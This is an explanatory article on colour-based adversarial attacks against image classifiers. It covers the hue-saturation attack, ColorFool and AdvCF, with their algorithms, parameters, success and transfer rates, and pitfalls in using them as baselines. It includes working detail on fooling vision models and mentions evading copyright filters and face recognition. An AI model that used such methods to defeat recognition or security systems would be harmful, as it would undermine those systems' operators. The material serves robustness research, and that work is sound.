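# Colour and attribute attacks on image models (SemanticAdv, ColorFool, AdvCF) and their use as baselines

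## What is an unrestricted adversarial image, and which attacks do the names refer to?

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a computer-vision model gets it wrong while people still see the same content. The model is most often an image classifier, a neural network that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "street sign". Most methods for making adversarial images add noise too faint to see. A smaller group recolours the picture or changes an attribute of the person in it, such as hair colour, and anyone comparing the result with the original would notice the difference. SemanticAdv, ColorFool and AdvCF belong to this group, and researchers who propose newer attacks often use them as baselines for comparison. The names "SemanticAdv" and "AdvCF" each refer to two different attacks, so readers need to know which one the experimenters ran to interpret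 a score.

### Attacks with a limit on the pixel change

A digital photograph holds three numbers for each pixel, the intensities of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Researchers measure how far an altered image x′ is from the original x by subtracting one from the other and combining the differences into a single number, called an Lp norm. The L0 norm counts the changed values, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An Lp-bounded attack searches for an x′ that fools the model while keeping ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is a limit the attacker sets in advance.

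Under an L∞ limit of 8, an attack may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8, so a strong red pixel of (200, 30, 30) can end up anywhere between (192, 22, 22) and (208, 38, 38). The usual attacks work in steps. At each step they compute the gradient of the model's error, which gives the direction to move each pixel value to increase the error. They move every value in that direction, then clip any that fall outside the allowed range. In *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, the paper that presents AdvCF, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ran one such attack with a limit of 8 on 32-by-32 pictures and 16 on photographs of ordinary web size.

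The limit keeps the change hard to see. It also means experimenters don't have to ask people what the altered picture shows, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when no pixel value has changed by more than 8. But it leaves defenders only a narrow range of changes to guard against. They can smooth away the faint noise with a filter, or retrain the model on images altered within the limit, which is called adversarial training. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) start from this weakness in *ColorFool*, and add that small perturbations often fail on a model whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

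### Why researchers dropped the limit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a more basic complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need a change that nobody could detect even beside the original, but found no compelling example. Attackers may well prefer a subtle change, because it gives them deniability or more time before they are caught, but they will use a coarser one if it fails. In one of their examples, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. His viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. In another, a group of banned people try to get past face-recognition cameras and a few guards. The guards do not know the faces on the list, so a disguise only has to look like a real face.

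Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that Lp norms measure the differences people see. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most pictures the shift is large in every Lp norm. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can look nearly identical to it or badly damaged.

Their paper separates several rules that an attacker might have to obey, two of which are important for colour attacks. An *indistinguishable* change is one that a person cannot detect when comparing the altered image with the original. A *non-suspicious* image raises no doubt when a person sees it alone. If an attacker repaints a red car blue, the change is easy to detect next to the original, but a viewer who never saw the red car has no reason to suspect it. If the driver's face is also blue, the image fails both tests. Zhao and colleagues use this distinction to justify AdvCF,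 arguing that outside the laboratory people see an adversarial image without the original to compare it with.

The colour attacks follow two of Gilmer and colleagues' rules. The attacker must preserve the content of a given picture, and the result should also look real. Not every attacker needs the second rule. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, does not care if the ring turns green. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic case that fits it, and this applies to colour attacks as much as to faint noise. The best candidate in the colour literature is probably privacy. Someone recolours a holiday photograph before posting it, so that automatic scene recognition fails while friends still see a pleasant picture. The attacker here is the owner of the photograph, who wants the colours to look natural.

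Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, also dropped the requirement to start from an existing picture. They proposed a contest in which defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get the model's code and parameters and may submit any image. An attacker wins if every human judge agrees that the image plainly shows one of the two objects and the model confidently names the other. The contest uses human judges because only people can settle what an image shows when it need not be close to a labelled original, and the same reason applies to colour attacks.

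An unrestricted attack has no Lp limit on how much it changes the pixels, but the resulting image must keep its meaning and look natural. *ALA* (2022), a paper on attacking image lightness, sorts unrestricted attacks into geometric (transformations such as rotation), semantic and colour attacks.

### A definition with three conditions

Early papers defined "same meaning" and "natural" only loosely. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) defined the attacker's problem as follows: given an image x, find an image x* for which Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x), where F is the classifier and Ω is the human visual system. They wrote that the images should be smooth and look natural, but their general formula doesn't include this requirement. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on people, found the same imprecision across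 the literature and proposed a testable definition.

It starts from an original x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. A transformation without an Lp limit on the pixels turns x into x′. The new image is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. The label that human annotators most often give x′ is the label they most often give x.
2. The model gives x′ some other label.
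3. People rate altered images as "modified" about as much as they rate real ones. In symbols, |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a human rating of how modified a picture looks and Δ is a tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues use Δ = 0.2.

Fazlija and colleagues call the third condition "imperceptibility", which can confuse readers because raters may still be able to tell the altered image from the original. The condition concerns how an image looks on its own, so it fits non-suspicious images rather than indistinguishable ones. The standard for comparison is the collection the originals come from, not ideal photographic quality. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web photographs, is full of old, low-resolution pictures with strange lighting. People suspect some of those too, so altered images only have to avoid suspicion about as often as the originals do.

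As written, the third condition compares averages over many images, so an attack could meet it even if a few of its images were obviously altered. It also means that an attack can't be called unrestricted if people can tell its images are doctored, however often they fool the model. Most authors are less strict and call an attack unrestricted because of how it works. Under that looser usage, whether an attack meets the third condition has to be tested by experiment. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, three of them colour attacks, and report that none met it.

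An attack's success rate, the share of attacked images that the tested model gets wrong, depends on which images a paper counts. Hosseini and Poovendran count a picture that the model already gets wrong as an adversarial example with zero change. Fazlija and colleagues exclude such pictures, because an attacker could otherwise claim success without changing the image. They also exclude pictures with several valid labels and images that a generative model creates from scratch, so many possible entries to Brown and colleagues' contest would fall outside their definition.

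### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients to find a useful direction for each step. A query-based black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and tries one image after another until something works. ColorFool needs only the predicted label, while other attacks also need the model's confidence in each label to judge whether the last attempt came close. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the image against one model, the surrogate, and then uses it on another model without having queried that model.

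Papers use "black-box" for both settings without gradients, queries and transfer. Shamsabadi and colleagues use it for queries, and write "unseen classifier" when they mean transfer. Zhao and colleagues made their images against the Inception-V3 classifier and labelled its column "white-box" and the columns for four other classifiers "black-box". ColorFool therefore has a white-box score in their results although it never uses gradients, and its black-box scores there are transfer scores. Black-box success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

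An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, such as identifying a photograph of one person as a certain other person, which is harder. Gilmer and colleagues use this difference to check experiments. An attacker with more knowledge or an easier goal should never do worse than one with less knowledge or a harder goal, because the first can always copy the second. When a paper reports the reverse, the most likely explanation is that an attack's search for adversarial images got stuck.

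### Three ways to write down a colour

All the colour attacks alter the same stored numbers in the end, but they differ in the coordinates in which they make the change.

RGB is the storage format, with one channel each for the intensity of red, green and blue. Each channel mixes colour with brightness, so changing one channel usually shifts both.

HSV roughly separates colour from brightness. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, running from 0 to 1 as red passes through orange, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is colourfulness, from 0 (grey) to 1 (as vivid as possible). Value represents brightness and is the largest of the red, green and blue intensities. The red pixel (200, 30, 30) has hue 0 and value 200. Shifting its hue a third of the way round the wheel turns it into (30, 200, 30), a strong green with the same saturation and value. Its red and green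 intensities have each changed by 170, more than twenty times the change allowed by an L∞ limit of 8.

Lab follows human vision more closely. Its L channel is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a channel runs from green at −128 to red at +127, and the b channel from blue at −128 to yellow at +127. Equal distances in Lab are meant to look about equally large to a person, unlike equal distances in RGB or HSV. When the red pixel turns green, its value stays at 200, but its lightness rises from about 43 to about 71 under the standard conversion. An attack that holds value fixed can therefore still make parts of a picture look plainly lighter or darker. Holding L fixed instead is meant to prevent this.

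### Two SemanticAdvs and two AdvCFs

Hosseini and Poovendran's method shifts the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another, and leaves value unchanged. They called the results "color-shifted images" but gave the method no short name. When Shamsabadi and colleagues compared ColorFool with it, they called it "SemanticAdv" in their text and "SemAdv" in a table. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) also uses "SemanticAdv", and other papers shorten it to "SAE". The description "hue-saturation attack" avoids the name clash.

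Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) chose the same name in the same year for a different attack. Their attribute-editing *SemanticAdv* uses a generative model to edit one attribute of a picture, such as hair colour or expression in a portrait, and tunes the edit until a face-recognition system mistakes the person for somebody else. The word "semantic" has a different meaning in each paper. Hosseini and Poovendran meant that the picture still shows the same object. Qiu and colleagues meant that a person could name the change. Shamsabadi and colleagues, who subtitled their paper "Semantic Adversarial Colorization", meant that ColorFool first divides the picture into regions such as sky, water and people, and then recolours them by different rules.

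AdvCF usually stands for Adversarial Color Filter, an attack by Zhao, Liu and Larson. It adjusts a colour curve like those in photo-editing software, using gradients to find a shape that fools the model. The AdvCF paper cites the same researchers' 2020 conference paper, *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, as the work it extends. The attack was called ACE in that earlier version, which constrained the curve differently. ACE adds a penalty that grows as the curve departs from a straight line, while AdvCF sets hard limits on the curve's parameters. These are L∞ limits, but AdvCF still counts as unrestricted because they apply to the curve and not to the pixels, which can change a lot. The AdvCF paper also adds a defence, a user study and further tasks. *ALA* (2022) still includes ACE in its survey of colour attacks, and a score under that name may come from the earlier version.

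The other AdvCF is a physical attack. In *Adversarial Color Film*, Hu and Shi (2022) use a genetic algorithm to choose the colour and density of a translucent film, based only on the classifier's confidence scores, then print the film and hold it in front of the camera lens. They report success rates of 95.9% in simulation on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 80.8% on 26 indoor photographs and 86.7% on 105 outdoor ones.

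| Attack | Labels in papers | Authors and year | What it changes | Access | Tasks in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-saturation attack | SemanticAdv, SemAdv, SAE | Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018 | Hue and saturation of the whole picture | Queries | Object classification |
| ColorFool | ColorFool | Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2019 preprint, 2020 conference | Lab a and b channels, region by region | Queries | Object and scene classification |
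| Attribute-editing SemanticAdv | SemanticAdv | Qiu and colleagues, 2019 preprint, 2020 conference | One attribute, through a generative model | White-box, then transfer | Face verification, facial landmarks, street-scene segmentation |
| Adversarial Color Enhancement | ACE | Zhao and colleagues, 2020 conference | Colour curve, with a penalty | White-box | Image classification |
| Adversarial Color Filter | AdvCF | Zhao and colleagues, 2020 preprint, revised 2022 | Colour curve, with hard limits | White-box, then transfer | Object and scene classification, segmentation, aesthetic rating |
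| Adversarial Color Film | AdvCF | Hu and Shi, 2022 | Light reaching the camera, through a coloured film | Queries, with confidence scores | Object classification |

When a later paper lists "SemanticAdv" as a baseline, the task suggests which attack the name refers to. The attribute-editing attack on faces needs a generator trained on portraits with labelled attributes, which is of no use on ImageNet classes such as fish and furniture. A "SemanticAdv" score on an ordinary object classifier is therefore more likely to belong to the hue-saturation attack. The paper's reference list is a more reliable guide than the task, because Qiu and colleagues also extended their method to street scenes with a different generator.

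## How do the hue-saturation attack and ColorFool find colours that fool a classifier?

The hue-saturation attack and ColorFool both recolour the original picture at random and submit the result to the classifier. If the label changes, the attack keeps that picture and stops. Otherwise, it tries another random recolouring of the original. The hue-saturation attack can give anything any colour, while ColorFool first locates people, plants, water and sky and restricts how their colours can change.

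### The hue-saturation attack: one shift for the whole picture

Hosseini and Poovendran started from shape bias, a finding in psychology that people learning a name for a new object go by its shape more than its size or texture. To them, a blue frog is still a frog. Earlier research had found a similar bias in networks trained on ImageNet, which suggested that a classifier should also recognise a blue frog, and the attack tests whether it does.

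Changing each pixel's hue separately would leave visible noise, so the attack gives every pixel the same shift in hue, δH, and the same shift in saturation, δS:

- new hue = (old hue + δH) mod 1
- new saturation = old saturation + δS, clipped to stay between 0 and 1
- new value = old value

Hue is circular, so "mod 1" wraps values past the end of the scale back to the start. Saturation has two ends, so the attack clips it to the range 0 to 1. The earlier red pixel, (200, 30, 30), has a saturation of 0.85. A shift of −0.3 fades it to (200, 90, 90). A shift of +0.3 would raise its saturation to 1.15, which is clipped to 1, giving (200, 0, 0). The ACE paper by Zhao and colleagues describes the attack as randomly adjusting the hue of each pixel, but the attack applies the same random shift to every pixel in the picture.

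White and grey pixels have a saturation of 0, so changing the hue alone doesn't affect them. But a positive saturation shift gives them all the same tint. A white shirt and a grey road can both turn pale green, which is one reason the results often look as if they were photographed through a coloured filter.

Hosseini and Poovendran set the maximum number of trials, N, to 1,000. On trial i, counting from 0, the attack draws the hue shift δH from between 0 and 1 and the saturation shift δS from between −i/N and +i/N. The first trial therefore changes only the hue. By trial 100 the saturation can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, and by the last trial it can move by almost the whole scale. Hosseini and Poovendran widen the range gradually because large saturation shifts make a picture grey or garish.

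The hue-saturation attack is meant to find the smallest saturation shift that changes the label. The search only approximates this, because it stops at the first success. If an image is first misclassified on trial 100, its saturation shift is at most 0.1, but another hue might have worked with a smaller one. The search also does nothing to keep the hue shift small, so the first trial may turn a red car cyan, on the opposite side of the colour wheel.

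Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The accuracy of VGG16, a 16-layer classifier, fell from 93.6% on the original pictures to 5.7% on the recoloured ones. The attack therefore fooled the network on about 94 of every 100 pictures it had first classified correctly.

The first trial fooled the network on a little over 14% of the pictures, so a single random colour change usually left the label unchanged. Accuracy fell to 5.7% because the attack could try up to a thousand recolourings of each picture and needed only one to succeed. With a single random recolouring of each picture, the network's accuracy would be much higher.

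Hosseini and Poovendran also tried to force particular wrong labels, and succeeded 35.4% of the time on pictures that VGG16 had classified correctly. Each picture had nine possible wrong labels, so the attack could reach slightly more than three of them on average. They attribute the limited success to the small search space, since the attack varies only two numbers.

### ColorFool: different rules for different regions

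The hue-saturation attack turns skin green as readily as it turns a car green. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed ColorFool to use the same kind of random search while avoiding the colours that people would notice first. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. A segmentation model, which is a separate neural network, assigns every pixel to one of 150 kinds of region. Its training data was ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which each region has a label.
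2. ColorFool picks out four "sensitive" categories: person, vegetation, water and sky. Everything else, such as walls, curtains, cars and furniture, is "non-sensitive".
3. It converts the picture to Lab and draws random shifts for the a and b channels. People get no shift. Vegetation, water and sky get shifts from limited ranges, and the rest of the picture may get any shift from −127 to 128 in each channel.
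4. On trial n it multiplies the shifts by n/N, where N is the maximum number of trials, and adds them to the original a and b values. The lightness channel, L, stays as it was.
5. It converts the picture back to RGB and submits it. If the label differs from the one the classifier gave the original, the search ends.

Shamsabadi and colleagues chose the four categories because people notice unusual colours in them, whereas a wall can be almost any colour without looking odd. They took the permitted ranges from earlier work on colouring black-and-white photographs, in which people had recommended colours for grey objects.

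ColorFool calculates the range of allowed shifts for each picture. If the a values in the vegetation run from l to u, the shift in a must lie between −128 − l and −u. For vegetation with values from −30 to −5, the limits are −128 + 30 = −98 and +5. A shift of −98 moves the vegetation to between −128 and −103, at the green end of the scale. A shift of +5 moves it to between −25 and 0, where the least green part is neutral. Any shift in between keeps all of the vegetation on the green side.

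The b channel, which runs from blue to yellow, works the same way. For vegetation, the shift must lie between −l and 127 − u, where l and u are now the lowest and highest b values. This keeps the plants on the yellow side. Water and sky must end up on the green side of a and the blue side of b.

| Region | Where a may end up at full strength | Where b may end up at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Person | No change | No change |
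| Vegetation | −128 to 0 (green side) | 0 to 127 (yellow side) |
| Water | −128 to 0 (green side) | −128 to 0 (blue side) |
| Sky | −128 to 0 (green side) | −128 to 0 (blue side) |
| Everything else | No limit beyond the scale itself | No limit beyond the scale itself |

Multiplying by n/N normally keeps a shift within its range, because a range such as −98 to +5 includes zero, so a fraction of any permitted shift is also permitted. This fails when the original colours are outside the range ColorFool treats as natural. Autumn leaves with *a* values from 10 to 40 get a range from −138 to −40, which doesn't include zero, so a full-strength shift has to turn them green. A red sunset has the same problem, because ColorFool's natural range for sky is based on daytime colours.

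The n/N factor also determines how strong the changes are. If N is 1,000, a draw of 100 moves the channel by 1 on trial 10, by 10 on trial 100 and by the full 100 on the last trial. The attack therefore makes mild colour changes to images that are easy to misclassify and stronger changes to the rest. A smaller N gives the attacker fewer trials and makes the changes grow faster.

The formula applies the same pair of shifts to all non-sensitive regions, so the colours of a car, a road and a brick wall move in the same direction in Lab. Vegetation, water and sky each have their own pair. ColorFool therefore varies at most eight random numbers, compared with two in the hue-saturation attack, and can change the colour of one part of a picture relative to another.

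Some combinations of L, a and b correspond to no RGB colour. ColorFool has to force the converted values back into the range from 0 to 255, which can change a pixel's lightness even though the formula leaves L alone. The effect is likely to be strongest in late trials, when the shifts are large.

Shamsabadi and colleagues open their paper with a photograph of a person that the classifier labels "suit". When ColorFool changes the colours of the surroundings but not those of the person, the label becomes "racket". The classifier was evidently using the background as well as the clothes.

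### How the two attacks did in ColorFool's own test

For the 2020 conference paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three classifiers that were already standard at the time: AlexNet, from 2012, and the 18-layer and 50-layer versions of ResNet, a newer and more accurate design. They used three collections of pictures:

- 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each of 1,000 classes;
- the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10;
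- 3,000 photographs of 60 kinds of place that people may want to keep private, from a 2018 challenge on image privacy.

The ColorFool paper compares ColorFool with the hue-saturation attack and four gradient-based attacks that add noise. The Basic Iterative Method takes repeated gradient steps within an L∞ limit, and a translation-invariant version smooths the gradients so that the images transfer better to other classifiers. DeepFool looks for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that alters the label. SparseFool tries to change as few pixels as possible.

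The ColorFool paper also includes tests of ColorFool-r, a version without the colour limits. ColorFool-r can turn people blue and the sky pink, so comparing it with ColorFool indicates how much the limits reduce the attack's success.

The table gives the success rates on ImageNet for images made against ResNet-50. The first column of figures is for ResNet-50 itself, and the other two are for transfer attacks.

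| Attack | On ResNet-50 | Transfer to ResNet-18 | Transfer to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 0.873 | 0.123 | 0.087 |
| Translation-invariant version | 0.992 | 0.235 | 0.176 |
| DeepFool | 0.983 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| SparseFool | 0.987 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Hue-saturation attack | 0.889 | 0.540 | 0.769 |
| ColorFool-r | 0.948 | 0.362 | 0.608 |
| ColorFool | 0.917 | 0.348 | 0.592 |

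ColorFool scored higher than the hue-saturation attack on the classifier under attack, 0.917 to 0.889. It did so for all three classifiers on all three collections, though often only slightly. On ImageNet pictures made to fool AlexNet, for instance, the scores were 0.995 and 0.994. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, where ColorFool scored 0.975 and the hue-saturation attack 0.863.

But the hue-saturation attack transferred better to other models. Of the images it made on ResNet-50, 76.9% fooled AlexNet, compared with 59.2% for ColorFool. In the full results, it did better in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset, surrogate model and target model. The exception was CIFAR-10 images made on ResNet-18 and tested on ResNet-50, where ColorFool's success rate was 41.5% and the hue-saturation attack's was 33.9%.

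ColorFool transfers much better than the four noise attacks, but three of them beat it on ResNet-50 itself. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that ColorFool outperforms all five other attacks in success rate and transferability, and the caption to the results table makes an exception for the hue-saturation attack's transfer scores. Shamsabadi and colleagues also report that ColorFool held up better against image filters and that its images scored about as high as the originals on an automatic quality measure.

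The success rate in this test is the share of all images for which the classifier labels the altered version differently from the original, whether or not the original label was right. AlexNet was right on only 51.7% of the unaltered ImageNet pictures, so many of the successes on AlexNet may have replaced one wrong label with another. Counting only pictures that the model first labelled correctly could give quite different transfer rates. The comparison between the attacks is less affected, because the test used the same pictures and the same rule for all of them.

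### Why does the cruder attack transfer better?

Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the hue-saturation attack's better transfer to its large colour changes across the whole image. These changes affect regions that classifiers rely on, which helps the images fool other models, but they also make the images look unnatural by altering regions where people are sensitive to colour. On this account, ColorFool transfers somewhat less well because it keeps colours more natural.

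The size and location of the colour changes explain why ColorFool transfers less well than the hue-saturation attack. ColorFool-r, which removes the colour limits on people, plants, water and sky, helps to separate the two factors. On AlexNet, removing the limits raises the transfer rate only from 0.592 to 0.608, still far below the hue-saturation attack's 0.769. Across all the classifiers and collections, ColorFool and ColorFool-r never differ by more than 0.04. The limits barely reduce ColorFool's success, which is a strength of the design, so they can't explain the gap in transfer.

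The size of the changes is a more likely explanation. ColorFool starts with tiny colour shifts and stops as soon as the surrogate gives a new label, so many of its images have probably only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary. Another model with a slightly different boundary may still classify them correctly. The hue-saturation attack keeps saturation changes small at first but may shift the hue by any amount from the first trial, so its images often go well past the surrogate's boundary.

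The results for images made on AlexNet fit this explanation. AlexNet is easy to fool, so ColorFool should stop early, with small shifts. Only 11.4% of the ImageNet images it made on AlexNet also fooled ResNet-50, compared with 35.9% for the hue-saturation attack, which doesn't start with small hue shifts. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that images made on a stronger classifier generally transfer better to a weaker one than the other way round, and cite earlier work that found the same.

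Lightness (L) may also matter, because the hue-saturation attack can change it a lot and ColorFool mostly leaves it alone. Changing lightness affects the contrast between an object and its background, which could fool many classifiers at once. The test didn't include a version of the hue-saturation attack that held L fixed, so it doesn't show how much this matters.

Shamsabadi and colleagues may also have run a different version of the attack from the original. They wrote their own implementation, and their paper describes it as drawing the hue and saturation shifts at random from between 0 and 1. The original attack draws the saturation shift from a range that starts at zero, widens slowly and includes negative values. If their program followed their description, it could only make pictures more colourful, and could do so by a large amount on the first trial. That would have improved transfer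 and made the images look worse, so the comparison could be somewhat exaggerated on both counts.

They give a different reason why ColorFool transfers better than the noise attacks. They suggest that a gradient attack such as the Basic Iterative Method overfits to one classifier because it adjusts the picture to that classifier's parameters, and that ColorFool's random choices prevent this. But the colour attacks also make far larger changes than the noise attacks, and the test doesn't separate the effects of randomness and size.

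A later comparison by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a noise attack can transfer about as well as ColorFool to several classifiers if the attacker allows enough noise. They made adversarial images against Inception-V3 and tuned the strengths of several attacks until their transfer rates were similar. With an L∞ limit of 16 on the noise, the iterative gradient attack reached 34.5% on ResNet-50, 36.7% on VGG19 and 33.2% on DenseNet121, compared with 41.6%, 27.2% and 29.3% for ColorFool. ColorFool was far ahead only on AlexNet (69.6% against 30.1%), which seems to be unusually sensitive to colour.

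### How much depends on luck?

Because ColorFool changes colours at random, two runs on the same picture can give different results. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this by running the attack 500 times on each of thirteen ImageNet pictures from different classes, with ResNet-50 as the classifier.

When every run on a picture succeeded, the attack typically needed few trials, and the number varied little between runs. Most runs on a given picture also ended with the same wrong label. This suggests that each picture has a nearby label that many different recolourings lead to, so an attacker can't expect to get a different wrong label by running ColorFool again.

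On other pictures the attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so the result depended partly on the random numbers drawn. Thirteen pictures are too few to estimate how common such cases are. When a later paper uses ColorFool as a baseline, a difference of a percentage point or so between it and another attack could be due to chance, unless the experimenters repeated the runs.

### What the attacker needs

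Neither attack uses gradients or confidence scores, but the attacker must be able to submit recoloured pictures repeatedly and see the label for each. ColorFool also needs the segmentation model, which the attacker can run privately, once per picture, before querying the target.

*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) surveys twenty recent black-box attacks and sorts most of them into score-based, decision-based (label-only) and transfer attacks. ColorFool uses only the classifier's predicted label, as decision-based attacks do, but the paper classes it as "non-traditional" because it has no L2 or L∞ limit.

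Many label-only attacks get more information from the classifier's answers than ColorFool does. For example, qFool, which the survey covers, first adds random noise until the label changes, which puts the picture near the boundary between two labels. It then tries many small random changes from that point and records which of them restore the original label. It uses these results to estimate the direction in which the boundary lies, then returns to the original picture and searches in that direction. After a failed trial, ColorFool and the hue-saturation attack try again with a wider range. They can't make use of a colour that almost worked, because the label is the same as for any other failed trial.

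This inefficiency matters if the target is an online service that charges for each picture or blocks users who send too many. A thousand trials on one photograph would be conspicuous. RayS, another attack in the survey, reached 98.9% on Inception-V3 with an average of about 748 queries per picture, while also staying within a noise limit.

Mahmood and colleagues warn against comparing success rates measured under different conditions. They consider three conditions an attack may have to meet: changing the label, doing so within a fixed number of queries, and keeping the image within a set distance of the original. They mark only the first for ColorFool's published success rates. It makes sense for an unrestricted attack to have no distance limit. The missing query budget matters more in practice, because ColorFool's search has a maximum number of trials, and both its success rate and the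 strength of its colours depend on that maximum.

When Zhao and colleagues ran ColorFool on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with at most 500 trials each, it fooled Inception-V3 on 60.2% of them and took 40 seconds per picture on one GPU. The iterative gradient attack took 10 seconds per picture and always succeeded. Shamsabadi and colleagues reported much higher success rates for ColorFool on ImageNet, from 91.7% to 99.5%, but they did not attack Inception-V3, which Zhao and colleagues found the hardest of their five classifiers to fool. The number of trials may also have contributed to the difference. Zhao and colleagues consider it unfair to ColorFool to compare the attacks directly on Inception-V3, because the others could use the model's gradients.

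### What goes wrong when the segmentation is wrong

ColorFool protects the colours of sensitive regions only if its segmentation model identifies them correctly. If the model overlooks a hand at the edge of a photograph, those pixels count as non-sensitive and may turn purple while the face keeps its normal colour. If the model mistakes a lake for a road, the lake can turn red. The search doesn't filter out such results, because it stops as soon as the classifier's label changes, whatever the picture looks like.

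Smaller errors appear along the edges of regions. ColorFool gives each pixel the colour shift of its region, with no blending between neighbours. If a person's outline is slightly too wide, a rim of unaltered background surrounds them, and if it is too narrow, a strip of hair or sleeve gets the wall's colour shift. Zhao and colleagues noticed such artefacts when they inspected ColorFool's images by hand, and attributed them to imperfect segmentation.

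They also found unrealistic colours on objects outside the four protected categories, which better segmentation would not fix. ColorFool treats bananas, golden retrievers and fire engines as non-sensitive, so it may turn any of them blue even if the segmentation model outlines them perfectly. The four categories were chosen with outdoor scenes in mind and leave out ImageNet's many animal and food classes, for which people have firm expectations about colour. Someone could add more categories, but would have to choose each one by hand and decide which colours count as natural for it.

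If the segmentation model mislabels a statue or a poster as a person, the attack is weaker because ColorFool leaves that region unchanged and has less of the picture to recolour. A close-up portrait can limit the attack even when the labels are correct. If a person fills the whole frame, ColorFool has nothing to recolour, and every trial submits the original photograph again.

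## How does AdvCF optimise a colour filter?

AdvCF, the colour filter of Zhao and colleagues (not the camera film of Hu and Shi), uses gradients to improve its recolouring. After each attempt, it calculates how a small change to the recolouring would affect the classifier's scores, then adjusts the recolouring in the most useful direction. ColorFool and the hue-saturation attack do not use information about how close a failed recolouring came to working. Because AdvCF needs a model's gradients, it is a white-box attack on either the target or a surrogate.

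AdvCF recolours an image with curves like the ones photographers adjust in Photoshop or Lightroom. A curve turns each intensity into a new one. If the red curve bulges upwards in the middle, medium reds become stronger, while the weakest and strongest reds stay where they are. Zhao and colleagues took their version of the curve from Exposure, a 2018 system that retouches photographs automatically.

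### A curve made of straight pieces

The attack rescales intensities from 0–255 to 0–1 and divides that range into K equal pieces. Each piece has one parameter, θ, and the curve is a straight line within it. An intensity x in piece k becomes:

F(x) = (θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁)/S + (K·x − (k − 1)) · θₖ/S

Here S is the sum of all K parameters. The first term is the curve's height at the start of piece k. In the second term, K·x − (k − 1) is the position of x within that piece, from 0 to 1, and θₖ/S is how much the curve rises over the piece.

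Every parameter starts at 1/K, which makes the curve a straight diagonal and leaves the picture unchanged. Suppose K is 4 and the first parameter doubles, giving 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 1.25. An intensity of 0.3 lies in the second piece, which runs from 0.25 to 0.5. The first piece contributes 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The second piece rises by 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the intensity is 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 of the way through it, so it adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The new intensity is 0.44. On the 0 to 255 scale, about 77 has become 112.

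The other three pieces are now flatter, even though their parameters haven't changed, because dividing by S keeps the total rise at 1. The curve always runs from 0 to 1, so pure black and pure white pixels don't change.

AdvCF uses a separate curve for each of red, green and blue. With 64 pieces per curve, it adjusts 192 numbers, while the hue-saturation attack adjusts two and ColorFool adjusts at most eight. An attack that adds noise to a 299-by-299 photograph adjusts 268,203.

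A curve changes a given intensity the same way everywhere in the image, so if a red intensity of 77 becomes 112 in one pixel, it becomes 112 in all of them. AdvCF therefore adds no speckle, and it doesn't leave a rim around a badly segmented person, as ColorFool can. But it can't protect skin or sky, because a face and a brick wall with the same intensities change in the same way.

### Following the gradient

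To use gradients, the attack needs a number that measures how close the classifier is to making a mistake. Zhao and colleagues use the Carlini-Wagner loss, which they took from a 2017 noise attack. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label before it converts the scores into probabilities. If Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i and l is the original label, the loss is:

L(x′) = max( Z(x′)ₗ − max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ l}, −κ )

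The expression inside is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If "goldfish" scores 12 and the runner-up scores 9, the loss is 3. The classifier mislabels the picture when this difference becomes negative. The constant κ sets how far another label's score must exceed the original's before widening the gap stops lowering the loss. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

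The search then runs as follows:

1. Set every parameter to 1/K.
2. Calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the curve parameters.
3. Divide g by its L2 length and move the parameters a distance α in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − α·g/‖g‖₂.
4. Clip any parameter below 1/K up to 1/K, and any parameter above ε/K down to ε/K.
5. Apply the new curves to the original picture, and repeat from step 2 for up to T rounds. The output is a version that fools the classifier.

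Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step equally long before clipping. The main experiments used K = 64, ε = 16, α = 1 and T = 100, so each parameter had to stay between about 0.016 and 0.25. A step of length 1 spread evenly over 192 parameters would move each by about 0.07, nearly a third of that range, so the parameters can reach their limits within a few steps.

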